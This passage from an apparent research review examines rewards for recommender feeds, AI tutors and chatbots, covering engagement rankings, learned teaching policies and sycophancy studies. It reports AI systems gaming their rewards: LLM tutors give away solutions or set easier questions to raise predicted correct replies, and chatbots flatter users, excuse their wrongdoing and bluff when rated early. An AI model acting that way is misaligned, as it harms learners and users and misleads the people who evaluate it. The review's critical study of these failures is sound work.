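All three versions also had a new architecture, which accounts for part of every gain. Their gains in time spent in the app differ by at most 0.03 percentage points, which is too little to rank them, since the first report treats about 0.1% as the smallest statistically significant change. Likes, comments and shares differ much more, because the P-Score includes such interactions while the direct reward consists almost entirely of watch time. Both rewards come from behaviour, so the experiment provides no evidence on whether elicited judgements would have done better or worse.

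The *OneRec-V2 Technical Report* argues that direct feedback avoids reward hacking because it reflects what users really prefer. Direct feedback does remove one cause of reward hacking, since it involves no predictor whose errors a policy could exploit. But Kleinberg and colleagues' model shows that even accurately measured watch time can be a misleading sign of what users prefer.

Neither reward accounted for the interests of people who make videos. When Kuaishou let the new system handle every request from a test group, likes rose by 15% on the main app and comments by 29%, but views of newly posted videos fell by 45%. Rewarding a policy for viewers' reactions does little to encourage it to show videos that nobody has reacted to yet, even though a feed needs new videos in the long run. The report calls this a critical challenge. *Reward Guided Decoding for Generative Recommendation* (2026),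 Kuaishou's more recent work on live streams, still uses predicted behaviours such as clicks and long views to steer what the system generates.

### Learning what a reaction means

OneRec-V2 adjusts for how long each person usually watches, but it treats a long view as a good sign for everyone. In *Personalized Reward Learning with Interaction-Grounded Learning (IGL)*, Maghakian, Mineiro and colleagues (2023) try to learn what reactions mean for different users, without setting any weights by hand.

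The method starts by guessing which article a reader saw from her reaction to it. Suppose a feed shows her one of ten articles at random, so each has a 10% chance of appearing, and she comments only on the one she feels strongly about. If she comments, a model of her habits can identify the article with certainty. If she scrolls past, each of the other nine has an 11% chance, so her reaction gives almost no information. Another reader taps "haha" on everything, so his reaction gives no information about which article he saw.

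The method treats a reaction as meaningful if knowing it more than doubles the probability assigned to the article that was shown. This threshold follows from the assumption that people are indifferent to more than half of what a random feed would show them. An indifferent reaction then rules out less than half of the articles that could have been shown, so it can't double the probability of any that remain.

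A meaningful reaction can be positive or negative, so designers must specify at least one signal that is always negative, such as a dislike, to tell the two apart. In a test on data from an image recommender with hundreds of millions of users, a version of the method without this signal produced 34% more dislikes than the company's existing reward, apparently because it treated every strong reaction as a success.

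The full version did about as well as the existing reward, which engineers had built by hand from several behaviours. Its estimated clicks and dislikes were both 7% higher, but both margins of error included zero. The paper's discussion says the method outperformed the hand-built reward, which these figures don't support. Matching that reward without hand-set weights is still useful. The method also did better than a policy trained only on clicks. Compared with a common baseline, dislikes were 8% lower with the new method and 31% higher with the click-trained policy, which also got slightly fewer clicks.

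A second test simulated readers of five American news outlets on Facebook. The posts and reaction counts were real, but the researchers generated the individual reactions and inferred from the totals which posts each group had enjoyed. They compared the new method with one policy that rewarded emoji reactions and another that rewarded comments, two behaviours that Facebook had favoured. Only the new method worked consistently well for all five groups, while rewarding comments left three of them more dissatisfied.

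The method is "personalized" only in a limited sense. Each user in these tests reacted only once, so it could learn only what reactions mean for certain kinds of user rather than for each individual. It also assumes that a person shows approval in the same way whatever the content. Readers who copy a chatbot's facts but not its advice, as in the earlier example, break this assumption. Maghakian and colleagues acknowledge that reactions can depend on content, and say that the problem can't be solved unless that dependence is restricted in some way.

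### When surveys raise engagement too

Survey-trained rankings raised engagement in all three tests and improved survey answers in the two that measured them. These experiments don't establish that pleasing people is the same as keeping them on the app.

If a feed already maximised time in the app, adding a survey could not increase it. The gains therefore show that the survey answers contained information about future behaviour that the behavioural predictors had missed. The two aims might still conflict once a feed had used that information.

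Suppose a designer gives predicted survey answers a weight of w in the ranking. With invented numbers, satisfaction rises by 10w percent, while time in the app changes by 2w − 5w² percent:

| Weight on the survey | Satisfaction | Time in the app |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | +1% | +0.15% |
| 0.2 | +2% | +0.20% |
| 0.4 | +4% | 0 |
| 0.6 | +6% | −0.60% |

A company that judges the test by time in the app will choose 0.2 and can truthfully report that both measures improved, but it will never learn, or at least never publish, what its users would have preferred at 0.6. The boosts in these experiments seem to have been small (Meta described its own as "modest"), so they may all come from the top rows of such a table.

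Selective publication probably adds to the problem. The companies' own employees wrote up the three survey tests, and all three led to gains the company wanted. A ranking that left people happier but using the app less would have been harder to launch and perhaps harder to publish. We can't tell from the published record how often that happens.

If giving even a small weight to people's survey answers can raise both satisfaction and use, as these results suggest, a company can't assume that using surveys will reduce engagement. The rise in satisfaction also makes it more likely that people spent the extra time because they had more reason to stay, and not because of what Kleinberg and colleagues call system 1.

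It makes this more likely but not certain, because the surveys ask about one video at a time. Someone can be satisfied with each of 60 videos and still regret the hour she spent watching them. To find out, a company could keep users in their randomly assigned groups for several months, then ask whether they are glad they spent that time in the app, and publish the answers even if usage fell.

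## Trials in teaching, where the outcome can be tested

People who take a course usually want to gain knowledge or a skill, and a test can measure much of that. Whether a tutor's reward comes from predictions of what students will do or from someone's judgement of the teaching, an examiner can test the students afterwards and mark their answers without looking at the reward. If the reward rose but the marks didn't, the reward was a poor measure of what students learned. Film sites and chatbot companies have no such test, so their experiments mostly compare one measure of use with another.

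### A forgetting curve as the reward

Flashcard software can use a simple model of the student called the exponential forgetting curve, which *Unbounded Human Learning* (2016) traces to work by Ebbinghaus in 1885. The chance of recalling a word t days after the last review is

$$P(\text{recall}) = e^{-t/s}$$

where s is the strength of the memory, measured here in days. After s days, the chance has fallen to 37%. Adding up the chances for all the words on the day of the test gives the number of words the student should recall on average, and a tutor can use that number as its reward. This is a behaviour-based reward with a hand-written predictor, and designers also choose which day counts and how much each word is worth.

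The tutor also needs a rule for how much a review strengthens a memory. Researchers broadly agree that spaced reviews strengthen memory more than cramming does, but they still debate the details. Suppose the tutor can review a word three times before a test on day 20, and the first review gives the memory a strength of 5 days. Under an invented "doubling" rule, each later review doubles the strength, while under an invented "spacing" rule, it adds twice the number of days since the previous review.

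| Review days | Strength (doubling) | Recall on day 20 | Strength (spacing) | Recall on day 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 4 and 8 | 20 | 55% | 21 | 56% |
| 8, 9 and 10 | 20 | 61% | 9 | 33% |

A tutor that relied on the doubling rule would have the student cram, and would expect her to recall 61 words out of 100. If the spacing rule were true, she would recall 33, whereas she would have recalled 56 if she had spread out her reviews. Past records might not have revealed the mistake, because the two rules give almost the same predictions for students who spread out their reviews. Errors in models of people can distort any reward based on behaviour, but here a test on day 20 would reveal them.

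Reddy, Levine and Dragan trained a tutor of this kind in *Accelerating Human Learning with Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2017). To choose the next word, it used the last word shown, whether the student had recalled it and the time since that word's previous review. It had no access to the strength of the student's memory. The students were simulated using three models of forgetting. According to 1cademy's *Analysis (Accelerating Human Learning With Deep Reinforcement Learning)*, a set of study notes on the paper, the tutor did better than the ordinary schedules under one model but sometimes did worse than them under the other two. It also did worse than a schedule with access to the simulated students' hidden parameters.

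### Half a century of trials

*Where's the Reward?* (Doroudi, Aleven and Brunskill, 2019) reviews 41 trials with real students, some run in the 1960s, that compared a teaching policy learned from data with other ways of choosing what a student does next.

| Result | Trials |
|---|---|
| The learned policy beat every alternative | 21 |
| It helped only the weaker students | 4 |
| It beat some alternatives but not all | 4 |
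| No significant difference | 10 |
| An alternative beat the learned policy | 1 |

These figures add up to 40, though the review gives the total as 36 in one place. Whichever total is used, the learned policies won more than half the time.

Many trials compared learned policies with weak alternatives. Of the 24 trials that the review counts as successes, 17 compared the learned policy only with a random order or with other learned policies that had not been shown to teach well. Only about a third of the trials without a significant effect used such weak alternatives. Learned policies also did less well in classrooms, where they outperformed the alternatives overall in 3 of 15 trials and helped only the weaker students in another 4.

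The results depended heavily on the subject being taught. Learned policies won 11 of 14 trials on flashcard-like tasks such as foreign vocabulary. Psychologists have good models of how people forget single facts, learning one word hardly affects learning another, and most of the students were beginners with plenty of room to improve. When topics built on one another, as in fractions, no learned policy beat every alternative. Doroudi and colleagues conclude that designers should combine data with psychological theory.

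In several unsuccessful trials, researchers made the same mistake as in the review-schedule example. They chose a policy by simulating it under a single student model, which overestimated how well the policy would do. Doroudi and colleagues recommend simulating each policy under several plausible models. They did this for their own fractions tutor and chose a policy that did better in simulation under several models, but it taught no better than the alternative. The students differed from those in the earlier data. The problems also came in a different order, which none of the models had taken into account.

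Two trials in the review rewarded something other than learning. One policy minimised the time students spent on each problem, and another maximised the number of levels they completed in an educational game. Both policies succeeded on these measures, but neither result shows that students learned more.

A trial that Richard Atkinson published in 1972 also tested students' own judgement. His policy for teaching German vocabulary used a model of the students' memory to choose words, and earned a reward for each word learned permanently, as measured by a delayed test. It did 108% better than a random order. Students who chose their own words did 53% better than random, so their judgement was useful, though less effective than the model.

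Among more recent work, *Large-scale randomized experiment reveals machine learning helps people learn and remember* (2020) states its main finding in its title. *Reinforcement Learning for the Adaptive Scheduling of Educational Activities* reports that a learned policy for an online course compared well with two alternatives when learning, the number of assignments and dropout were considered together. This combined result is harder to interpret, because fewer assignments or lower dropout could make up for less learning.

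### Five months of Python

*Effective Personalized AI Tutors via LLM-Guided Reinforcement Learning* (Chung, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) avoided several of these weaknesses. The researchers taught Python to students at ten high schools in Taipei for five months. All the students had the same lessons and the same chatbot, which withheld answers until a student had made a real effort. Half the students worked through practice problems in a fixed order from easy to hard, which is common and a fairer comparison than a random order. For the other half, an algorithm chose the difficulty of each problem.

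The algorithm estimated each student's starting level, speed of learning and highest attainable level. It based these estimates partly on how many serious attempts a problem had taken and whether the student had asked the chatbot for explanations or just for the answer. It then simulated many possible sequences of problems, picked the one that led to the highest predicted performance, and gave the student the first problem in it. After each problem, it updated its estimates and planned again.

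At the end, students sat a written exam without any devices. Those with personalised sequences scored 0.15 standard deviations higher, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 0.02 to 0.28. An effect of this size would move a median student to about the 56th percentile. Chung and colleagues equate it with six to nine months of schooling, but this assumes that a year of school adds 0.2 to 0.3 standard deviations, a figure from other subjects and countries. The analysis covers 770 of the 1,047 participants. It excludes students who dropped out or whom the researchers flagged for cheating, among others, although dropout did not differ significantly between the groups.

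Beginners gained 0.22 standard deviations, while students who already knew some Python gained almost nothing. Nie and Brunskill (2024), in *Learning2*, likewise report a trial in which a learned tutoring policy helped students who started with low scores.

Both groups in Taipei completed about the same number of problems, but students given personalised sequences spent more time on the platform, and this extra time statistically accounts for nearly all of the gain. That doesn't prove that the time caused the gain, since nobody assigned students to spend longer. A company with only its logs would have seen engagement rise, as it would with a more gripping feed, but the exam showed that this rise came with more learning. The algorithm was also designed to raise predicted performance, so keeping students busy was not a goal in itself.

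### Tutors that talk to simulated students

A policy that only chooses the difficulty of problems has few ways to earn reward without teaching. A language model that writes its own explanations has many more, and the simplest is to give the student the answer.

Scarlatos, Baraniuk and colleagues (2025), in *Training LLM-based Tutors to Improve Student Learning Outcomes in Dialogues*, combined predicted behaviour with judged teaching. They scored each possible message from a maths tutor by

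$$\lambda\,P(\text{student's next reply is correct}) + (1-\lambda)\,(\text{teaching quality})$$

A behavioural predictor estimated the probability that the student would reply correctly, and GPT-4o judged the quality of each message, including whether it identified the student's mistake and withheld the answer. The researchers then trained a small model to prefer the higher-scoring messages. With λ at 0.5, the predicted chance of a correct reply was 65% for the trained model, compared with 49% for GPT-4o and 45% for human tutors, and its messages were rated close to GPT-4o's in quality.

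The trained tutor had learned to set easier tasks. In one conversation about profit on chocolate-dipped strawberries, GPT-4o asked the student to recalculate the total profit, while the trained tutor asked for $50 divided by 2. Breaking a problem into steps can be good teaching, but an easier question raises the chance of a correct reply even if the student learns nothing. The 65% figure also comes from the same predictor that supplied the reward. Two volunteers ranked the trained tutor's messages as the most likely to lead to a correct reply, but their rankings barely agreed (a correlation of 0.06, where 1 is full agreement).

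Dinucu-Jianu, Macina and colleagues (2025), in *From Problem-Solving to Teaching Problem-Solving*, rewarded whole conversations instead of single messages. After each conversation, a language model playing the student tried the same problem again, with the tutor's words still visible. The reward was the share of correct attempts, minus a penalty λ if AI judges rejected the teaching. If hints led to the right answer 60% of the time, telling the student the answer always did, and the judges rejected only telling, then hinting would earn 0.6 and telling 1 − λ. Telling would earn more whenever λ was below 0.4.

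| Penalty λ | Rise in correct answers (percentage points) | Conversations that gave away the solution |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 36.2 | 89.5% |
| 0.5 | 30.9 | 25.1% |
| 0.75 | 25.3 | 10.6% |
| 1.0 | 24.7 | 18.4% |
| 1.25 | 29.1 | 15.1% |
| 1.5 | 21.2 | 5.4% |

By its own measure of success, the worst tutor in the table was the best. The penalty helped, although not in a steady way.

In October 2026, some of the same researchers tried to make it useless for the tutor to tell the student the answer. In *The Assistance Dilemma*, Macina, Kapur and Sachan (2026) tested the simulated student on a new version of the problem and hid everything the tutor had said, so only the student's own words could help. They measured the gain as a share of the possible improvement. For example, a rise from 40% to 55% correct is 15 points out of a possible 60, or 0.25.

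The tutor still gave away the solution in 61% of conversations. Doing so no longer raised the reward, but it didn't lower it either, so training did not discourage it. When the researchers added a fixed penalty for giving away solutions or making factual errors, the share fell to 31%. The simulated gain was almost the same with the penalty (0.25) as without it (0.23), so the gain alone could not be used to tell whether the tutor was teaching or giving away solutions. These figures come from one training run of a small model for each version.

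Training also changed how the largest tutor taught. It prompted students to justify their answers more than twice as often as before, although nobody had explicitly rewarded this, but it stopped assigning independent work. The benefits of independent work build up over many problems, and each training conversation covered only one.

None of these three studies tested its tutors on real students. More realistic simulated students might help, and Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *StudentSim*, built simulations from the records of 60 real learners. In chess, the simulations predicted a player's actual move 51% of the time, compared with 23% for GPT-5.4 in the same role. Experts preferred a chess tutor trained with such a simulation to one trained with GPT-5.4, but Yang and colleagues did not measure whether anyone's chess improved. They also scored the simulations' response to advice by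 whether the simulations switched to the correct answer, not by how real learners responded. In chess and maths, the real learners had never heard the advice, because a language model had written it. A simulation that follows advice too readily would reward a tutor for explanations that real learners might ignore.

*Do LLM Tutors Actually Teach?* (Adak, Hazra and colleagues, 2026) examined 88 studies of language-model tutors. Of these, 77 evaluated the quality of the teaching, but only 34 reported any later outcome for the learner or the task.

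In *AI tutoring can safely and effectively support students*, the LearnLM Team and Eedi (2025) tested Google's LearnLM on 165 students at five British secondary schools. Students who had its support solved 66.2% of new problems on later topics, compared with 60.7% for those who had only human tutors. Google had trained LearnLM on a mixture of synthetic and human-collected data, so the trial supports careful training for teaching in general but can't show which reward is best.

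### Students as judges of teaching

Instead of using simulated students, a company could ask real ones which explanation taught them more and train a preference reward model on their answers. Deslauriers, McCarty and colleagues (2019) give a strong reason for caution in *Measuring actual learning versus feeling of learning*. They randomly assigned students in introductory college physics courses either to lectures by experienced, highly rated instructors or to active classes, where students worked on problems themselves. Both groups received the same content and handouts. Students in the active classes learned more but felt they had learned less.

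In interviews reported in The Hechinger Report's *College students often don't know when they're learning*, some students called the active classes "disjointed" and worried that nobody would correct their mistakes. Because a smooth lecture feels like progress, a reward model trained on these students' impressions would favour the lecture, and more ratings would only make its predictions more confident. A chatbot trained on such ratings could learn to give clear, complete answers, as the simulated tutors did from a badly designed test.

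Students' judgements can still be useful. Doroudi and colleagues cite evidence that learners can judge quite well which words they know, and suggest using these judgements to help a tutor decide what to teach next. But a student may know that she has forgotten a word without knowing which kind of lesson would have made her remember it. Experts might judge lessons better than students do, but the results from Scarlatos and colleagues' volunteers show how hard it is to predict the effect of a single message.

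### An outcome chosen in advance

Teaching also makes it easier to decide which version of a person should count, the one before the change or the one after. A tutor is supposed to change the student, and someone who signs up for a Python course has usually agreed to that change in advance. A feed that changes people's tastes to earn more reward is worrying partly because nobody asked for the change.

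When a behavioural predictor targets an outcome that people have endorsed, such as learning, raising the reward can help them. The trials with real students support this best where the predictor uses a good model of learning and the policy has few ways to raise the reward without improving learning. The evidence is much weaker for language-model tutors, whose rewards mostly come from simulated students. The trials also don't show that predicted learning is a better reward than judgements of teaching quality, because none randomly assigned students to tutors trained on each reward.

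A test still measures only part of what a student wants. A final exam doesn't measure whether she will remember the material in a year or enjoy programming enough to continue, and a tutor that never assigns independent work may leave her less able to learn alone. If a company trained its tutor directly on exam marks, it would need a different test to find out whether students had learned the subject or only how to pass the exam.

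## Surveys and audits: what people say about what the systems chose

There is no definitive test for a feed or for a chatbot that gives advice about a quarrel, but researchers can still check such a system against something other than its own reward. They collect what it showed or said to people, then ask those people questions whose answers are not used in its training. If the system learned from clicks, they can ask whether people wanted the posts. If it learned from judgements, they can look at how people think and act after taking its advice.

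### What Twitter chose and what its users wanted

In February 2023, Milli, Carroll and colleagues audited Twitter's feed, which ranked tweets by predicted engagement (*Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media*, 2023). They recruited 806 American adults through an online marketplace for paid tasks. Participants had to follow at least 50 accounts and open Twitter at least a few times a week.

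A browser extension collected the first ten tweets the ranking would have shown each participant, and covered the page so she couldn't read them yet. The researchers also fetched the ten most recent tweets from accounts she followed. She read both sets mixed in random order. For each tweet, she reported what the author seemed to feel, how it made her feel and whether she wanted to see tweets like it. The table gives the difference between the two feeds in standard deviations of the chronological tweets.

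| Outcome | Engagement feed compared with chronological feed |
|---|---|
| Anger expressed, all tweets | +0.47 |
| Anger expressed, political tweets | +0.75 |
| Anger felt by the reader | +0.27 |
| Happiness felt by the reader | +0.12 |
| Hostility to the other political side | +0.24 |
| Reader's opinion of the other side | −0.17 |
| Wanted to see such tweets, all tweets | +0.06 |
| Wanted to see such tweets, political tweets | −0.18 |

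If anger followed a bell curve, a typical tweet from the engagement feed would be angrier than about 68% of chronological tweets. The researchers had expected the engagement feed to make readers happier and less angry, reasoning that a company tests its ranking for retention and that pleasant feelings bring people back. Instead, readers felt more of every emotion in the survey.

In Twitter's own A/B tests, people had spent more time on the platform with the engagement ranking than with the chronological one. In the audit, people liked the tweets chosen by the engagement ranking only slightly more overall, and they liked the political tweets it chose less. Time spent was therefore a poor guide to whether people wanted the political tweets.

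The audit tested only one behaviour-based reward, with the weights Twitter was using at the time. Other weights might have produced a feed that people liked more. The chronological feed reflects the ranking as well as users' own choices, because users often follow accounts that the ranking has shown them, and people who post learn to write what it promotes. Participants were also younger and more likely to be Democrats than Twitter users in a national survey. But every participant judged both feeds, so age or politics alone can't explain the difference between them.

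### Ranking by stated preference

Milli and colleagues then used the answers to build a third feed. They scored each tweet 1 if the participant wanted to see more like it, 0 if she was indifferent and −1 if she didn't. They then selected the ten highest-scoring tweets out of roughly twenty, breaking ties at random.

The alternative feed contained less anger, sadness and anxiety, more happiness, and fewer partisan or hostile tweets than the engagement feed. But it was less partisan almost entirely because it dropped tweets from the reader's political opponents. Hostility fell mainly because the feed showed fewer attacks on the reader's own side, while attacks on the other side stayed about as common. Readers' opinions of the two sides did not differ significantly between the feeds.

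When the researchers changed the rule to break ties in favour of tweets without hostility, hostile content fell sharply, and readers saw no more from their own side than in the other two feeds. Readers' stated preferences had not changed, but the designers had added a value of their own, which could affect the feed because so many tweets had equal scores.

A real platform might get better or worse results than these. It might do worse because it would have to predict most of people's answers, as Meta does for Facebook Reels, whereas the new feed used each person's actual answers. It might do better because it could search millions of posts for civil ones from the other side, which people might be glad to read. The researchers had only about twenty tweets per person to choose from, and engagement ranking had picked half of them.

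### Replies that take the user's side

Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) ran a similar check on chatbots, studying what happens to people who receive the replies they rate highly. In *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, published in *Science*, they first measured how often 11 language models endorsed what a user had done or planned to do. The models, all now old, included GPT-4o and versions of Claude, Gemini and Llama.

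| Material | Endorsed by people | Endorsed by the models |
|---|---|---|
| 3,027 requests for advice | 39% | 48% more often |
| 2,000 Reddit posts whose authors the community had judged in the wrong | 0% | 51% |
| 6,560 statements about harmful or dishonest actions | Not measured | 47% |

The paper's headline finding is that models endorsed users "49% more often than humans". This seems to mean percentage points, since the chart for the advice requests labels each model with its difference from the human 39%. On that reading, the models endorsed the user in about 87% of the replies that either endorsed or rejected the action. Most replies did neither and were not counted, which left the median model with 885 replies to the 3,027 requests.

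The 0% for the Reddit posts is also partly due to the researchers choosing posts on which the community had ruled against the poster. An individual Reddit user would have sided with some of these posters. It is still striking that the models excused about half of the people whom the community had found at fault.

Three experiments then tested how such replies affect people. In the first two, people imagined being in one of four conflicts from Reddit, on the side the community had judged to be wrong. They read a reply that either endorsed or criticised their behaviour. In the third, people discussed a conflict from their own lives with a chatbot for eight turns. The table gives the estimated effect of the sycophantic replies on scales from 1 to 7.

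| | Imagined conflict (804 people) | Imagined conflict (801 people) | Own conflict (800 people) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Belief that they were in the right | +2.07 | +1.55 | +1.03 |
| Willingness to make amends | −1.34 | −1.04 | −0.49 |
| Rated quality of the reply | +0.64 | +0.90 | +0.46 |
| Likelihood of coming back | +0.83 | +0.96 | +0.61 |

When participants wrote to the other person in the conflict, 75% of those who received criticism apologised or admitted fault, compared with 50% of those who received endorsement. In the second experiment, the researchers told some people that a human had written the reply. Readers trusted a reply less when they thought an AI had written it, but the reply influenced them just as much.

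In the third row of the table, people asked to rate quality gave higher ratings to the replies that made them less willing to apologise. This is the worrying result for anyone who trains on elicited judgements, because a preference reward model trained on those ratings would learn to side with the user.

It is less certain how much worse these replies served people. A crowd had decided who was at fault in the imagined conflicts, but nobody had done so for the real ones, and some participants may have been right not to apologise. The comparison chatbot also criticised users instead of staying neutral, so the experiments show that people prefer agreement to disapproval but don't show whether they prefer it to balanced advice.

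A later study, *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues, 2026), included a neutral chatbot. In it, 500 people talked briefly to a sycophantic, a neutral and a challenging chatbot, without labels, and chose one to continue with. They chose the sycophantic one 54.6% of the time, compared with the third expected by chance. People who picked it tended to say that it understood them best, but were no more likely than other participants to say that it gave the most useful advice. Fewer people might therefore have chosen it if they had been asked which chatbot was most useful rather than which they wanted to keep talking to.

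### Advice that people could see through

Conlon and Schwardmann (2026), in *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, found results pointing the other way. They gave 1,500 people choices from 30 economic tasks, such as how to invest money or how much to share with a stranger. Participants said which way they were leaning, then decided either after talking to a chatbot or without one. The *Science* experiments had no group without AI.

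The chatbot was 29 percentage points more likely to raise an argument if it supported the user's leaning. Talking to it still brought people with opposite leanings 0.22 standard deviations closer together. Of 249 researchers surveyed in advance, 82% had predicted that it would push them apart. People probably learned something from the chatbot and discounted its flattery.

When Conlon and Schwardmann instructed the chatbot to be more sycophantic, it did less to bring people together, and users found it less useful and less enjoyable. Users therefore want only a limited amount of agreement, and a reward model trained on their ratings would not push a chatbot towards ever more flattery. The researchers also sent their tasks to 102 other models and found no trend towards more sycophancy in newer ones.

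The two sets of results can both be true, because people have much more pride at stake when describing a fight with a sister than when deciding how to split an investment. They can also often check an argument about an investment, while a chatbot asked about the fight hears only one person's account.

### Thumbs-up at the time, regret afterwards

*Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) examined 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's Claude from one week in December 2025, whereas experiments use invented chatbots and paid participants. Two of the four researchers work at Anthropic. The team looked for exchanges that could lead users to form false beliefs, make moral judgements that weren't really their own, or act in ways that didn't fit their values. They call this disempowerment potential because they could rarely tell from a transcript whether the harm occurred.

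To protect privacy, AI models read the conversations. A small model discarded irrelevant ones, such as purely technical conversations, and a larger model graded the rest as none, mild, moderate or severe. Over 95% of its grades fell within one level of a human's. This test is lenient because a one-level error can move a conversation from mild to moderate, and the later analysis of user ratings counted only moderate and severe cases.

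Severe cases were rare. The most common kind, in which Claude confirmed a delusion or made something up, occurred in 0.076% of conversations (about one in 1,300). Moderate or severe cases occurred in about 8% of conversations on relationships and lifestyle, but in less than 1% of those on software. In typical cases, Claude declared a partner "toxic" or "narcissistic" after hearing only one side, or wrote romantic messages that the user seemed to send word for word.

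The researchers then examined more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated thumbs-up or thumbs-down. Conversations with moderate or severe potential for any of the three harms had a higher share of thumbs-up than average. This doesn't prove that users liked the disempowering part, because they rated whole conversations and saw no alternative reply. But if they had noticed and disliked it, the ratings should have been lower.

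Some conversations contained signs that the harm had happened. In about fifty, users had sent messages that Claude drafted or coached, often to a partner or relative, and many regretted it at once, using phrases such as "it wasn't me". These conversations got far fewer thumbs-up than average, partly because regret was one of the signs the researchers looked for. Users who had adopted a false belief, such as that others were conspiring against them, mostly went on believing it, and their conversations got more thumbs-up than average.

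Sharma and colleagues tested a preference reward model of the kind used to train Claude. They wrote 360 conversations designed to tempt a chatbot into disempowering replies, sampled 32 replies to each, and used the reward model's scores for best-of-n sampling. This did not change the share of disempowering replies much. They ran the same test with an artificial scorer that always avoided such replies and another that always chose them, which showed that the share could have fallen or risen.

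The reward model therefore did better than the thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, but it offered no protection. Anthropic had trained it for honesty and harmlessness as well as helpfulness, so a model trained only on which replies people liked might have done worse. The AI grader also classified some nearly identical replies differently, so the researchers caution that the true effect may be even smaller than measured.

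### Two gaps

On Twitter, what people did differed from what they said about the same tweets. A natural explanation is Kleinberg and colleagues' model, in which a person has an impulsive self and a reflective self. The impulsive self stops at an angry post that the reflective self would not have asked for. Asking the reader what she wants narrows the gap.

That explanation doesn't fit the sycophancy experiments. Participants there were asked directly about quality and had time to think, but they still preferred the replies that made them less willing to apologise. The mismatch was between how they judged the advice at the time and how it affected them.

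Behavioural signals don't correct this error. The participants who rated sycophantic replies higher also said they were more likely to come back. A company that trained on ratings and checked the result against retention could find that both had improved, while its users became worse at settling quarrels. Agreement between the two signals isn't reassuring here, because both reward making people feel they are right. A 2025 update to GPT-4o showed that a product can become too sycophantic.

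The stated-preference feed on Twitter had some of the same weakness. Asking participants what they wanted removed much of the anger, which they could recognise and dislike, but the feed stayed one-sided because that was part of what they liked. Participants who could choose their tweets removed criticism of their own side and kept criticism of the other.

People's general priorities may not be enough to identify the best reply. *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards* (2026) compared what people said they valued in AI replies with how they rated particular ones. Ratings were most strongly associated with length, which the survey of priorities hadn't asked about. An increase of one standard deviation in length went with a rating 5.6 points higher, compared with 3.7 for relevance to the prompt. A designer who worked only from the stated priorities would therefore have missed the feature that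 best predicted the ratings. Longer replies may have contained more of what people needed, so the result doesn't show that the ratings were mistaken.

### Judging after the outcome

If people judge too early, designers could wait to see the outcome before collecting feedback. *RLHS* (2025) proposes a faster substitute, hindsight simulation. A real or simulated user acts on a chatbot's advice, for example by buying something, and a model simulates what happens next. The evaluator sees this simulated outcome and then gives feedback, which becomes the training signal.

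Suppose a customer asks whether a cheap tent is waterproof, and the assistant doesn't know. If it says yes, she buys the tent and is delighted. If it admits that it doesn't know, she buys a dearer tent with a guarantee and is mildly annoyed. With invented ratings out of 5, and a 40% chance that the cheap tent keeps the rain out:

| | Rating at the time | Average rating after a wet night |
|---|---|---|
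| Claims the tent is waterproof | 5 | 0.4 × 5 + 0.6 × 1 = 2.6 |
| Admits it doesn't know | 3 | 4 |

A customer who gives feedback immediately is rating her own forecast, which the assistant can influence, so the assistant learns to bluff. It learns to be honest when the feedback comes after the outcome, but only if the simulation is right about tents. If the simulation wrongly assumed that 90% of cheap tents are waterproof, bluffing would average 4.6 and again score higher than honesty.

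The tent is also an easy case because the customer finds out whether it was a good choice when it rains, and the assistant can't influence that. The regretted messages in Claude's logs were similar because the recipient replied or blocked the sender. Someone who decides not to apologise after a sycophantic conversation gets no such feedback. She never sees the friendship an apology would have saved, so a year later she may still think the advice was good. The users who came to believe in conspiracies were even less likely to discover their mistake, because they read ordinary events as further proof.

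In Ibrahim and colleagues' main experiment, people's ratings didn't reveal the problem with a sycophantic chatbot, even after repeated use. The researchers randomly assigned 1,364 people to a sycophantic, neutral or challenging chatbot, or to none. Those with a chatbot discussed personal problems with it in 12 sessions over three weeks. People with the sycophantic chatbot kept rating their conversations as more helpful than people with the other chatbots did, and felt increasingly understood by it. By the end, they were slightly less satisfied with their dealings with other people than those with the neutral chatbot (5.51 compared with 5.70 out of 7).

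That difference is small, social satisfaction was not one of the study's main measures, and time spent with others didn't change detectably. But if the effect is real, participants could not have reported it by rating the chatbot, because they couldn't know how satisfied they would have been without it. The researchers could detect it only by comparing randomly assigned groups on a question that wasn't about the chatbot.

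Information can change people's judgement even before any outcome is known. In *LLMs as Oracles* (Cheng, Lam and colleagues, 2026), 52 people donated their chatbot histories, about 140,000 prompts, and received a report on how often they had asked AI to make personal judgements or decisions for them. They had underestimated how often they did this. Many were surprised and dissatisfied, and planned to do it less. The participants were volunteers, and the report's designers had chosen the categories for sorting prompts out of concern about reliance on AI. A report that also counted the good decisions that followed might have left people happier with the same history.

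### Why later judgements might not count for more

A critic could say that this simply favours people's later judgement over their experience at the time. Their enjoyment of the conversation was as real as their regret, and judgements made in hindsight can also be wrong.

One problem with surveys is that people misremember their reasons. In *Users Mispredict Their Own Preferences for AI Writing Assistance* (2026), people chose when they wanted AI help with writing. In a survey afterwards, 66% of the 50 responses mentioned urgency, although it came up in only 20% of the reasons given at the time and had almost no relation to the choices. The effort a message required predicted the choices much better. A company that redesigned its product around these recollections would have made it worse. But the survey responses were explanations, and someone who misremembers why she wanted help can still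 be right that the help was bad.

A second fault is that the system may have shaped the person who later judges its choices. *Constructive Alignment* proposed scoring a whole course of events by whether the person still endorses it with the preferences she has at the end, which it calls reflective endorsement. The paper acknowledges that the result depends on when designers ask. Someone who moves to a new city on a chatbot's advice may regret the move after three months but be glad of it after three years.

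*AI emotional support is better only when chosen* (2026) shows that people's preferences about AI can change within a month of using it. After 28 days of conversations with AI, the share of participants who preferred AI to a person for discussing personal matters rose from 25.4% to 31.9%. The share rose from 31.6% to 43.2% among those assigned to discuss personal topics, but hardly changed among those assigned to other topics. A survey at the end of the month would therefore have given AI a better result than one at the start. Some participants may have discovered that AI suited them, while others may have got used to it.

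A person's later judgement can carry more authority than her earlier one if she has learned something in between from a source other than the system she is judging. The objection is right that the delay alone adds none. A customer who has slept in a tent she bought knows more about it than she did in the shop. Someone who has spent a month talking to a chatbot about her marriage knows more about the chatbot, but she may know no more about her husband's side of the story.

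## Two documented failures

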